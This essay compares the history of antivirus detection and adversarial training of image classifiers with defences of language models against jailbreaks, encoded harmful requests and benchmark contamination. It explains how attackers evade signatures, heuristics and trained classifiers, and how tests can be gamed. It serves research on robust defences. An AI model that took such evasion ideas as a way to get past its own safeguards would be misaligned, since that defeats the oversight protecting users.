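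A byte pattern is slightly more tolerant of changes to a file. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how researchers made the first ones. They looked for a sequence of instructions that appeared in every infection by a virus and in no other program, and the scanner then searched each file for it. If the bytes in a file were random, the chance of a 16-byte pattern matching at any given position would be about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. Real programs aren't random, but a researcher can choose a sequence that ordinary programs are unlikely to contain. The pattern still matches if the virus's author changes other parts of the file, but not if a change alters the pattern itself.

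Signatures wrongly flag harmless files that quote a virus. In *Testing Malware Detectors* (2004), Christodorescu and Jha printed a table of signatures that commercial scanners used. When they saved the document, the antivirus program on one of their computers quarantined it. A language model that refuses every request containing the word "bomb" makes the same kind of mistake.

### Self-altering viruses and emulation

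Virus writers responded to byte-pattern signatures by encrypting most of the virus with a different key in each infection, leaving only the short decryption routine unchanged. Scanners could search for that routine, but its length allowed only a short signature, which caused more false alarms. Polymorphic viruses then generated a new decryption routine for every infection. According to Nachenberg, some could produce "billions of billions of billions" of different routines. Antivirus companies at first wrote a separate detection program for each of these viruses. Each program took a trained researcher days or months to write, and these programs often flagged legitimate code as a virus.

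In the mid-1990s several companies adopted a better method, which Nachenberg calls generic decryption. The scanner ran the suspect program inside a simulated computer, where it could do no damage. A polymorphic virus had to decrypt itself before acting, and the decrypted virus was identical in every infection, so the scanner could search the simulated memory for an ordinary signature. To escape detection, virus writers now had to make the virus itself change with each infection, which is much harder than scrambling the file. Some later viruses, called metamorphic, did this.

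Emulation takes time, and Nachenberg estimated that running every program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses but be far too slow for users, while stopping after 15 instructions would miss some. An encoded harmful request poses a similar problem for a language model's defences. The model has to work out what the request means before it can answer, so a check on the decoded meaning can catch what a check on the original wording misses.

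### Family signatures and heuristics

Malware authors reuse code. Christodorescu and Jha give the example of the Sobig worm of 2003, whose versions A to F each added or changed small features. A family signature matches something the versions share, so an author has to rewrite the shared part to evade it.

Christodorescu and Jha tested how well three commercial scanners detected variants of known viruses. They built a program that changed a virus's code without changing what it did, and used it to make between 31 and 5,592 variants of each of eight Visual Basic viruses. The scanners detected all eight viruses in their original form. For four of the viruses, they also worked out how much of the code each scanner's signature covered. In five of the twelve combinations of scanner and virus, the signature covered the whole virus, and the scanner missed between 75% and 100% of the variants. In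 the other seven, the signature covered 3% to 41% of the code, and the scanner missed 5% to 85% of the variants.

Narrower signatures therefore tended to generalize better, but not reliably. One that covered 3% of a virus missed only 12% of the variants, while another that covered 6% of a different virus missed 85%. The result presumably depended on whether the matched part happened to survive the changes. Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues argue in *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* that the basic flaw of pattern matching is that it ignores what the instructions do.

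The test used only eight viruses, and its variants came from the researchers' program instead of real attackers. Christodorescu and Jha also warn against using the results to rank the scanners. But all three scanners would have scored perfectly on the original viruses, so a test on those alone would have revealed none of these differences.

Heuristics look for suspicious features in files that match no known malware. Fred Cohen, whose work in the 1980s founded the formal study of computer viruses, had already outlined the idea in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). An event that is rare in normal use tells the defender a lot when it occurs, so a system can raise an alarm once suspicious events pass a threshold. Cohen accepted that this would produce false alarms and misses, and pointed out that an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it, as spammers did with SpamAssassin's 5.0.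 Evading a heuristic costs an author more than changing a few bytes, but the author can check the result before releasing anything. By 2007, Andreas Marx and Frank Dessmann of the testing company AV-Test thought that malware which no scanner detected might be the work of an author who had adjusted it until that was so. Marx and Dessmann (2007) made this point in *The WildList Is Dead, Long Live the WildList!*

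### Testing frozen products on later malware

The testing organisation AV-Comparatives measured how well heuristics and family signatures generalized by freezing each product's updates on a certain date and testing it on malware that first appeared afterwards. In its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2012* (2012), eighteen products with signatures from 1 March scanned 4,138 malware samples that had appeared around 2 March. They detected between 47% and 95% of the samples without an internet connection.

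Scores had been lower two years before. For the test published in November 2010, AV-Comparatives froze the products on 16 August and tested them on malware from 17 to 24 August. The best product detected 62%, according to a summary on a Dell user forum, *AV-Comparatives November/2010 Proactive/Retrospective Tests Results* (2010). By 2012, AV-Comparatives had shortened the collection period to about a day and included only one sample of each variant, so the higher scores that year don't show that products had improved. Still, even the best product in 2010 missed more than a third of malware that was at most eight days newer than its signatures, whereas SpamAssassin's rules aged over years.

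Detection rates also have to be read alongside false alarms. In 2012, the product from the Chinese company Qihoo detected 95% but flagged 149 harmless files. ESET's detected 87% and flagged 2, and Microsoft's detected 77% and flagged none. The two products with the lowest detection rates flagged 64 and 79 harmless files, so more false alarms didn't always mean better detection. AV-Comparatives lowered the awards of products with many false alarms. Virus Bulletin's *Latest AV-Comparatives results released* (2009) reports that AV-Comparatives had done the same in 2009, when Avira led the detection table by some margin. In the next test, on over 23,000 samples from a single week, half of the 16 products still reached the top rating, according to Virus Bulletin's *AV-Comparatives releases latest retrospective figures* (2009).

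### Behaviour monitoring and cloud reputation

Behaviour monitoring tracks a program's actions while it runs, such as changing other programs or recording keystrokes. These actions are hard for a malware author to change because the harmful act is the malware's purpose. The author may be able to achieve the same result by different steps, but that takes more work than disguising a file.

In 2012, AV-Comparatives tested behaviour monitoring in products from eleven companies by running the samples the scans had missed. BitDefender's total protection rose from 82% to 97%, so its monitor stopped about five sixths of what had got past its scanner. PC Tools rose from 53% to 82%. Four products gained nothing. Some monitors only displayed a warning, or removed a few of the files the malware had created but left the malware itself. Even a good monitor acts only after a program has started, and by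 then the program may already have done some damage.

Deciding which behaviour is harmful is the harder problem. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, the computer scientist David Evans gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages. It could be malware, an ad blocker that the user wants, or a program the user accepted in exchange for something else. Evans concludes that deciding which behaviours are malicious is highly subjective. The same difficulty arises in refusal training, where a question about drug doses could come from a nurse or a poisoner.

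Cloud reputation uses information from outside the file. The product checks the company's servers for any reports of the file, how long it has existed and how many computers have it. A malware author can create a new file in seconds but can't easily give it a long, clean history on thousands of computers. Malware authors also find it harder to study detection rules that are kept on the servers. The weakness is that new harmless programs have no history either. In 2012, AV-Comparatives wrote that most cloud systems still relied on lists of known malware and usually couldn't judge a completely new file. Some products that relied heavily on the cloud still missed many of the March samples in June.

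AV-Comparatives later introduced a test in which products have internet access and any malware they miss runs. The test used about 38,000 samples. By then AV-Comparatives was receiving up to 300,000 new samples a day, many of them near-copies, so it grouped variants to keep any one piece of malware from dominating the score. Benchmarks of jailbreak prompts need similar grouping, because testing a model on a thousand rewordings of one role-play reveals little more than testing it on one.

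### Machine learning and the order of time

A machine-learning classifier learns whatever combination of features separates malware from harmless programs in its training data, so no person has to choose what it looks for. How hard it is to evade therefore depends on which features it learned, and its developers may not know what those are.

Published classifiers for Android malware had reached scores of up to 0.99 out of 1. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that the way researchers tested them had inflated these scores. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and retested two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. DREBIN uses thousands of yes-or-no features of an app's code and settings, and MaMaDroid uses the patterns in which parts of the app call each other. The score was F₁, which combines precision P (the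 share of flagged apps that are malware) with recall R (the share of malware that the classifier flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Researchers usually split their apps at random into training and test sets. A random split lets the classifier train on apps that are newer than the ones in the test, and it usually puts at least one member of every malware family into the training set. Pendlebury and colleagues compared it with training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from 2015 and 2016:

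| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Correct time order, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Correct time order, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The last row shows a separate error. MaMaDroid's best published score came from data in which 86% of the apps were malware, far above the share on real phones. If 90% of the apps in a test are malware, a classifier that flags every app has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, which gives an F₁ of about 0.95. MaMaDroid's 0.96 is only slightly higher. With 10% malware, flagging every app would score only 0.18.

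Pendlebury and colleagues drew up three conditions for a fair test. All training apps must be older than all test apps, the malware and the harmless apps must come from the same period, and the share of malware in the test must be realistic. The second condition prevents a classifier from learning to tell old apps from new ones, as the spam filter of Martins da Cruz and Cormack did with email. To compare classifiers over a long period, they also averaged the monthly score f over N months, with the first and last months counting half:

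$$\text{average} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_{N-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}f_N}{N-1}$$

Over two years, a deep-learning classifier that used the same features as DREBIN averaged 0.64, compared with 0.58 for DREBIN. But DREBIN did better in the first few months, so the better choice depended on how soon developers could retrain the classifier. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

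Evasion probably explains only part of the drop, because Android and its apps also changed during those years. But a random split hides the drop whatever its cause. If researchers divide jailbreak prompts randomly, near-copies of the same jailbreak will usually end up in both the training and test sets. Training on older attacks and testing on newer ones would give a more realistic result.

### The WildList and certification

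The WildList is a shared list of viruses that experts have reported spreading on real computers. In *The wild WildList*, Landesman (2007) dates it to 1993 and explains that its founders wanted to cut through marketing claims and identify the threats scanners should detect. Certification schemes adopted it as a standard. According to Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Procedures*, a product had to detect everything on the list and raise no false alarms on a set of clean files to earn the VB100 award.

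Marx and Dessmann showed how far the list had drifted from the malware people encountered. It had gained an average of 13 samples a month since 1995, while AV-Test was receiving about 225,000 new malware files a month by 2007. The list accepted only malware that copies itself, but 83% of the new malware in the first half of 2007 consisted of Trojans, which don't. Of the ten threats that Microsoft's desktop products blocked most often, only one could have qualified for the list.

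The schedule made passing easier still. Each list came out about 40 days after the month it covered, and many tests used a version three months old, to give companies time to add the missing samples. Some samples were five months old when the first product was tested on them. A company could pass by adding a signature for each one, even if its product would have missed them all when they were new. Marx and Dessmann also noted a conflict of interest, because the list's owner sold certifications and so benefited when products passed. Most of the people reporting viruses worked for antivirus companies, which had a reason not to report what their own products missed, though Marx and Dessmann called this pure speculation.

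*The Anti-Malware Certification Problem* (Seltzer, 2008) reports that many vendors also considered the list an outdated burden on their development work. Raimund Genes, Trend Micro's chief technology officer for malware, told The Register (2008) that VB100 was a "20th Century test" that measured only pattern matching. Trend Micro had recently done badly in the test, but Genes denied that this motivated his criticism.

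John Hawes of Virus Bulletin answered that the critics had misunderstood the purpose of the award. In *A commitment to quality and reliability* (2008), Hawes describes the list as a limited but unquestionable subset of malware. A competent company should already know everything on it, so a steady record of passes shows that the company does its basic work properly. Landesman added that the list helped users tell real antivirus products from fake ones that installed malware. Landesman also said, without giving figures, that the list had improved detection across the industry.

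The defence has some force, because plenty of products failed. eWeek reported that 17 of 37 products missed the award in one round on Windows Vista, including products from McAfee, Sophos and Trend Micro. iTnews' *Big names fail VB100 antivirus test* quotes Hawes as saying that several products had missed threats that had been circulating for months. A failure was therefore informative, but a pass was much less so because the test didn't measure protection against new malware, and the award misled buyers who thought it did. Virus Bulletin has since changed its test set, which now consists mainly of threats it has recently encountered itself, according to its *VB100 FAQs*.

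StrongREJECT's 313 public prompts could end up in the same position. Harmful answers to them would still indicate a real problem, but a model may refuse them all simply because it was trained on them.

### Cohen's impossibility result

Cohen proved in 1984 that no program can identify every virus without ever flagging a harmless program. If such a detector existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other files only if the detector classifies it as harmless. The detector would be wrong about this program either way, because the program would infect files if classified as harmless and infect nothing if classified as a virus.

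Cohen added that some detector can catch any given virus, but no detector can catch every virus. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) pairs Cohen's proof with Chess and White's later result, from 2000, that undetectable viruses exist.

Neither result shows how often a detector must be wrong. Evans points out that a proof like Cohen's needs only one program that a detector gets wrong, so a detector could still be right nearly all the time. A company can also choose which errors its detector makes. At the extremes, flagging nothing produces no false alarms and flagging everything produces no misses.

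Cohen and Evans seem to disagree about whether behaviour monitoring can be perfect. Cohen argued that perfect detection by behaviour is also impossible, because a compiler that compiles a new version of itself fits the definition of a virus, and whether it does harm depends on its input. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a behaviour monitor couldn't be perfect. The difference is mostly that Cohen's detector has to recognize whether a program is acting as a virus, while Evans's monitor blocks forbidden actions as they happen. Such a monitor doesn't have to predict anything, but someone has to define the forbidden actions in a way that doesn't also block useful programs.

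### Signatures that describe the software flaw

Much malware gets into a computer through a vulnerability, a bug that an attacker can use to make a program do something unsafe. An exploit is an input that triggers the bug. A conventional signature describes one exploit, but attackers can write many others for the same bug. *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures* (Brumley, Newsome and colleagues, 2006) presented a way to produce a signature for the bug itself from one exploit.

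They define the target as the set of all inputs that make the program unsafe:

$$L_{P,c} = \{x : T(P,x) \models c\}$$

Here P is the program, x is an input, and T(P, x) is the sequence of steps the program takes on that input. The condition c is met when one of those steps is unsafe, such as a write outside the program's allocated memory. A perfect signature would flag every input that leads to an unsafe step and no others.

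Brumley and colleagues use a toy program that reserves space for a four-character web address but copies addresses of any length. The sample exploit is a request with a five-character address, and a conventional signature might match those five characters. The signature they generated instead matches the letter g in upper or lower case, then any number of spaces, then at least five characters that aren't spaces. An attacker can change the characters in the address but still needs at least five of them to trigger the bug.

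They also tried the method on two real programs. For a small web server, the method took a little over a second to produce a signature that covered both attacks that crash the server and attacks that take control of it. For BIND, one of the most widely used programs for looking up internet addresses, the signature raised no false alarms on 1,000,000 real requests.

The prototype did less than the theory promised. Two types of request could trigger the web server's bug, but the signature covered only one because the analysis followed the path the sample exploit took through the program. Brumley and colleagues had a method for covering several paths at once, but it couldn't yet handle the very large functions in the two real programs, so they tested it only on toy examples. Caballero, Liang and colleagues later wrote that existing methods still had limited coverage and that small variations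 of an exploit could often evade the resulting signatures. They built a tool that covers many more paths.

Even so, this is the clearest case among antivirus methods of detailed feedback that generalizes. A single example was enough because the analysis used it to identify what makes the attack work. An attacker would need to find a different bug to get past a complete signature of this kind, which is usually much harder than rewriting an exploit. But the method needs a precise definition of an unsafe step, and Brumley and colleagues assume that someone supplies one.

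Nobody has such a definition for harmful answers. Most components of a harm metric, such as specificity, describe what harmful answers have tended to look like. The nearest equivalent to a vulnerability condition would be a component that measures whether the answer would help someone carry out the harm. A grader would have to judge that without being able to run a program to check.

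## Adversarial training of image classifiers: robust to which attacks?

Image classifiers are neural networks that sort pictures into classes such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make the classifier mislabel it. Adversarial training adds such pictures, with their correct labels, to the training data. Researchers in this field can define exactly which changes an attacker may make, so they can measure how well training against one attack protects a classifier against others.

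### The worst small change

Suppose a classifier has only three inputs. It multiplies them by the weights 1, −2 and 3, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive. The inputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) score 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.5, so the answer is "cat". An attacker who may change each input by at most ε = 0.1 does best by moving every input against the sign of its weight, to (0.4, 0.4, 0.1). The score is now 0.4 − 0.8 + 0.3 = −0.1, and the answer flips. In general the attacker can move the score by

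$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = 0.1 \times (1 + 2 + 3) = 0.6,$$

which is more than the margin of 0.5.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that neural networks are easy to fool mainly because small changes to many inputs add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by at most ε can move the score by as much as εmn. Random changes mostly cancel out. If the weights are all the same size, adding or subtracting ε at random moves the score by only about εm√n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the worst change moves the score nearly 400 times as far as a typical random one. Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same thing to happen.

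Adversarial training tries to solve a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and δ the attacker's change. L is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner part finds the change within the limit ε that raises the loss the most, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce that worst-case loss on average. If the worst-case loss were close to zero for every picture, no allowed change could fool the network.

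Developers can't compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so they train on the changes a particular attack finds. That attack is a proxy, like the grader in refusal training. It may miss the worst changes within the limit, and real attackers may not stay within the limit.

### Single-step training and label leaking

Goodfellow and colleagues' attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), calculates the gradient of the loss, meaning how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. It then moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

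$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

For a linear classifier, this is exactly the worst change. For a neural network, it is a guess based on a single gradient.

They tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. After training on a mixture of clean and attacked digits, with new attacks computed as the network changed, the error fell to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error on attacked digits between 86% and 90%, so the improvement came from training on the worst cases, not from adding noise. The error on clean digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

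Goodfellow and colleagues also saw something like metric gaming. When they applied adversarial changes to values inside the network instead of to pixels, training often just made those values very large, so a change of fixed size had little effect.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, moved to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A network trained and tested with FGSM classified 88.7% of attacked photographs correctly but only 76.6% of clean ones, at ε = 8 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to the picture, and the change is so simple and predictable that the network had learned to recognise it and infer the label from it. Kurakin and colleagues named this label leaking. It disappeared when they switched to a single-step attack that doesn't use the correct label and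 instead pushes the picture towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

Without the leak, single-step training still protected only against single-step attacks. These are the results at ε = 16:

| Attack on the test photographs | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, single-step training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
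| Many small steps towards it | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Kurakin and colleagues found that training on one single-step attack protected the network against all the other single-step attacks they tried, so it had learned more than a defense against one attack. But repeating the step a few times undid nearly all of this protection. Training on the many-step attack didn't help either, and they suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

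### Why training on a stronger attack lasted

A year later Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made many-step training work. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point within the limit and repeats a small FGSM step of size α. After each step it pulls back any pixel value that has moved too far:

$$\delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\left(\delta + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right)$$

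On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained a network against seven-step PGD with a limit of 8 out of 255. It classified 56.1% of photographs correctly under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Their MNIST network, trained with a limit of 0.3, classified 89.3% of images correctly under the strongest PGD attack they ran, which used 100 steps and 20 random starts. Networks trained on FGSM with the same limits had no robustness to PGD.

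To find out how close PGD comes to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures. The runs found many different changes to each picture, but the losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. So PGD probably finds about the worst change that any gradient-based attack could find, and a network that withstands it should largely withstand other such attacks. The experiment can't rule out rare changes that are much worse, but nobody seems to have found a way to exploit them reliably. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that many other published defences had failed once evaluators adapted stronger attacks to them, while PGD training remained effective.

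Network size also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave the same answer for every picture, although they could learn the task when trained on clean pictures. An attack can't change such a network's answer, but the network is useless, like a language model that refuses everything.

### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD training is slow, because each of its steps needs another gradient calculation. Wong and colleagues found that FGSM could do almost as well if it started from a random point within the limit instead of from the unchanged picture. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in several ways with a limit of 8/255 and tested them with a 50-step PGD attack:

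| Training attack | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the unchanged picture | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The networks that ended at zero were reasonably robust at first, but each lost all its robustness to PGD within a couple of passes through the data, even on pictures it had trained on. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) points out that accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, rises quickly when this happens. A developer who tracked only that accuracy would therefore mistake the collapse for progress. In the table, one of the two collapsed networks also has the highest accuracy on clean pictures.

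The collapse likely happens because FGSM, when started from the unchanged picture, moves nearly every pixel value by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network can learn to resist only those two changes. When Wong and colleagues ran PGD on a collapsed network, the changes it found tended to lie between the two. A random start adds these intermediate changes to training, but a step of 16/255 pushes the values back to ±ε, and the collapse returns.

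Wong and colleagues concluded that a rough attack is good enough for training as long as its examples cover the whole range of allowed changes, and that strong attacks are needed for testing. This partly contradicts Mądry and colleagues, who had recommended training against the strongest attack available. PGD training still scored a few points higher in Wong and colleagues' own table, so a stronger attack probably does help somewhat. The fast method is also fragile. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes catastrophic overfitting as a current problem for fast methods.

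The collapse doesn't show up at all in the training score, but it is easy to detect by occasionally testing with a different attack from the one used in training. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one small batch of training pictures after each pass and stopped training when accuracy dropped. This saved the network in the first row from collapse, with 38.9% accuracy under PGD but only 71.1% on clean pictures.

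### Robust overfitting

A network can also overfit to the pictures instead of to the attack. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks with PGD and tested them with PGD on new pictures. The loss on the training pictures kept falling throughout. The error on new pictures under attack reached a minimum and then rose:

| Collection | Limit | Lowest error under attack | Error at the end of training |
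|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Ordinary training rarely does this, and developers usually let it run as long as they can. In adversarial training, stopping early helped as much as years of research on better methods. TRADES, a newer method that many regarded as a clear advance on PGD training, had a published error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, but plain PGD training reached 43.2% when Rice and colleagues stopped it at the best point. The TRADES result had also depended on early stopping, and its error rose to 50.6% when they let training finish. The 43.4% and 43.2% figures are probably slightly too low, because the stopping points were chosen using the test images.

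Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting, including penalizing large weights and altering the training images. None of these did clearly better than early stopping alone. Adding unlabelled images sometimes did, but the results varied widely from one pass through the training data to the next.

Robust overfitting, which is gradual, and catastrophic overfitting, which is sudden, may have a common mechanism. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes both to the network losing features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. After catastrophic overfitting, the network's measured use of these features had almost disappeared.

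### Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another

The limit in most of these experiments, written ℓ∞, caps the change to each pixel value separately. An ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the sizes of the changes, so an attacker can alter a few pixels a lot. An ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker could also rotate the picture by a few degrees, shift it or warp it.

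Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. It classified 71.0% of images correctly under that attack, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes for each image, and 8.7% when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ changes and small rotations and shifts. Training on both kinds of change in each pair raised these figures to 61.1% and 65.7%. Both were about five points below what a classifier trained only on the harder kind achieved against that kind.

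Training a classifier on two kinds of attack separately didn't make it as robust to mixtures of them. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a rotation and shift with an ℓ∞ change, each smaller than the limit for that kind of attack alone, the accuracy of the classifier trained on both kinds fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes reduced accuracy much less.

They also proved that some trade-offs are unavoidable in a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals y, and d weak features each have mean yη and standard deviation 1. If, for illustration, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sum of the weak features has mean 300 and standard deviation 100 for the positive class, so its sign almost always matches the label. An ℓ∞ attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can shift that mean from 300 to −300 but can barely change the strong feature. An ℓ1 attacker with a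 total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can lower the sum of the weak features by only 2.

A classifier that resists one attacker must therefore rely on the features that the other can reverse. Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier in this model has an average error of at least 50% across the two attacks, no better than always giving the same answer. They added that real images are much more complicated, so the conflict may not be inevitable in practice.

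The MNIST results show how a network can pass a test without being robust. Pixels in MNIST are nearly all black or white, and the ℓ∞-trained network had learned to ignore any value below a threshold. This defends well against small changes to every pixel, but it also makes the loss flat around each picture. Attacks that follow gradients can then fail even when a larger change to a few pixels would make the network misclassify the picture. Researchers call this gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues had reported that their MNIST network kept fairly good accuracy under ℓ2 changes as large as 4.5. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network of the same design and included attacks that don't use gradients. Its accuracy fell to 11.3% under ℓ2 changes of size 2, so the robustness reported earlier was probably not real.

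The ℓ∞-trained network had a lower loss against gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than networks trained directly on those attacks, even though the directly trained networks turned out to be much more robust. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on all three kinds of attack at once, it learned the same threshold trick and scored only 52% under attacks that don't use gradients. A low training loss could therefore mean either that a network resisted the attacks or that it only hid the gradients they needed.

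Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran a larger comparison in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, using 32 attacks of five types on full-size ImageNet photographs from 100 classes. Training on strong elastic warping improved accuracy against strong warping but reduced it against all four other types. They also showed that testing only a narrow range of attack sizes can make robustness appear to transfer when it doesn't, because a weak enough attack does little damage to any trained network.

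In a follow-up, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), they held out six attacks from training altogether, including artificial fog, snow and distortions of the JPEG compression. A score of 100 means that a network does as well against an attack as the best networks trained specifically on it. For networks trained on ℓ∞ changes, the results were:

| Training limit (out of 255) | Accuracy on clean pictures | Score against ℓ∞ | Average score against six held-out attacks |
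|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against ℓ∞ changes up to a limit of 4 also gave substantial protection against fog, snow and the other held-out attacks. Raising the limit from 4 to 16 added another 17 points on the training attack but lowered the score by nearly 5 on the held-out attacks and by 9 on clean pictures. The curve has the same shape as the one Gao and colleagues found for reward models. But even the network trained at 32 scored more than twice as well on the held-out attacks as the one without adversarial training, so the effect isn't a shallow patch.

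The choice of training attack made a large difference. Networks trained on ℓ2 changes reached 50.7 on the held-out attacks, and one of them beat the ℓ∞-trained network in the fourth row on both clean images (82.3%) and held-out attacks (46.8). The ℓ2-trained networks did worse on the ℓ∞ score, so nobody could have inferred these results from that score.

A more ambitious idea is to define the limit by how different two pictures look to a person. Mądry and colleagues had already suggested looking for better measures of visual similarity, and Laidlaw and colleagues later developed a perceptual defence meant to work against kinds of attack the developer hasn't seen. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) cites that defence as earlier work on the problem. In principle, such a limit covers rotations, fog and pixel noise at once, but it depends on a learned or calculated measure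 of similarity, and an attacker can look for changes where that measure differs from human judgement.

### The cost in accuracy and the position in 2026

Training for robustness usually makes classifiers less accurate on unmodified images, just as refusal training can cause over-refusal. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, single-step training lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point but gave little lasting protection. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design without adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues found an exception on MNIST, where adversarial training slightly improved accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training improves accuracy when a network would otherwise overfit a small dataset, and reduces it when the network already fits a large one poorly.

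Progress has been slow on the standard test, which uses CIFAR-10 images, limits changes to 8/255 and applies AutoAttack, a fixed combination of strong attacks. The RobustBench leaderboard lists a 2019 model at 59.5% accuracy. The best of the three models in CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, from 2023, reaches 71.1%. The record may be higher by now, since that list is short and has nothing newer. Still, after years of work on one small dataset and one exactly defined attack, the 2023 model fails on more than a quarter of the images. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) notes that a human would probably give the same answers on CIFAR-10 even at the largest changes it tested. In the same paper's tests on a set of larger photographs, one model looks most robust against FGSM and another against PGD.

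Larger models seem to help, but the evidence for images is limited. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the average success rate of attacks falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The average covers random noise, masks over parts of the picture, and natural changes of style or quality. None of these attacks searches for the model's particular weaknesses, so the result is little evidence of robustness to an adaptive adversary.

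*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a more relevant study, analyses text classifiers trained to recognise spam and attacked with GCG, a method that uses gradients to search for text that changes the answer. The aim was to bring the attack's success rate below 10%. The computing power needed for adversarial training grew roughly as model size to the power 0.60, more slowly than the computing power for the original training. As a share of the original training, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. But when the models were trained against a weaker attack that just tried random pieces of text, no model reached the target.

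### Certified defences

A certified defence proves that no change within the limit can alter the classifier's answer, so it doesn't depend on which attack anyone has thought of. One way to get a certificate is to bound how fast the scores can change. If m(x) is the gap between the highest class score and the next, and no such gap can change by more than K per unit of change in the input, the answer is safe whenever

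$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m(x)}{K}.$$

In the three-input example, the gap is 0.5 and K is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so the answer can't change unless some input changes by more than 0.5 / 6 ≈ 0.083, and the successful attack used a change of 0.1.

K is called the Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that nearly every standard network without attention layers has one, and therefore has some kind of certificate. It is hard to find K and to keep it low enough for the certificate to cover changes of a useful size. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), randomized smoothing and networks designed around this constant are the leading methods for ℓ2 changes. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture and picks the most common answer.

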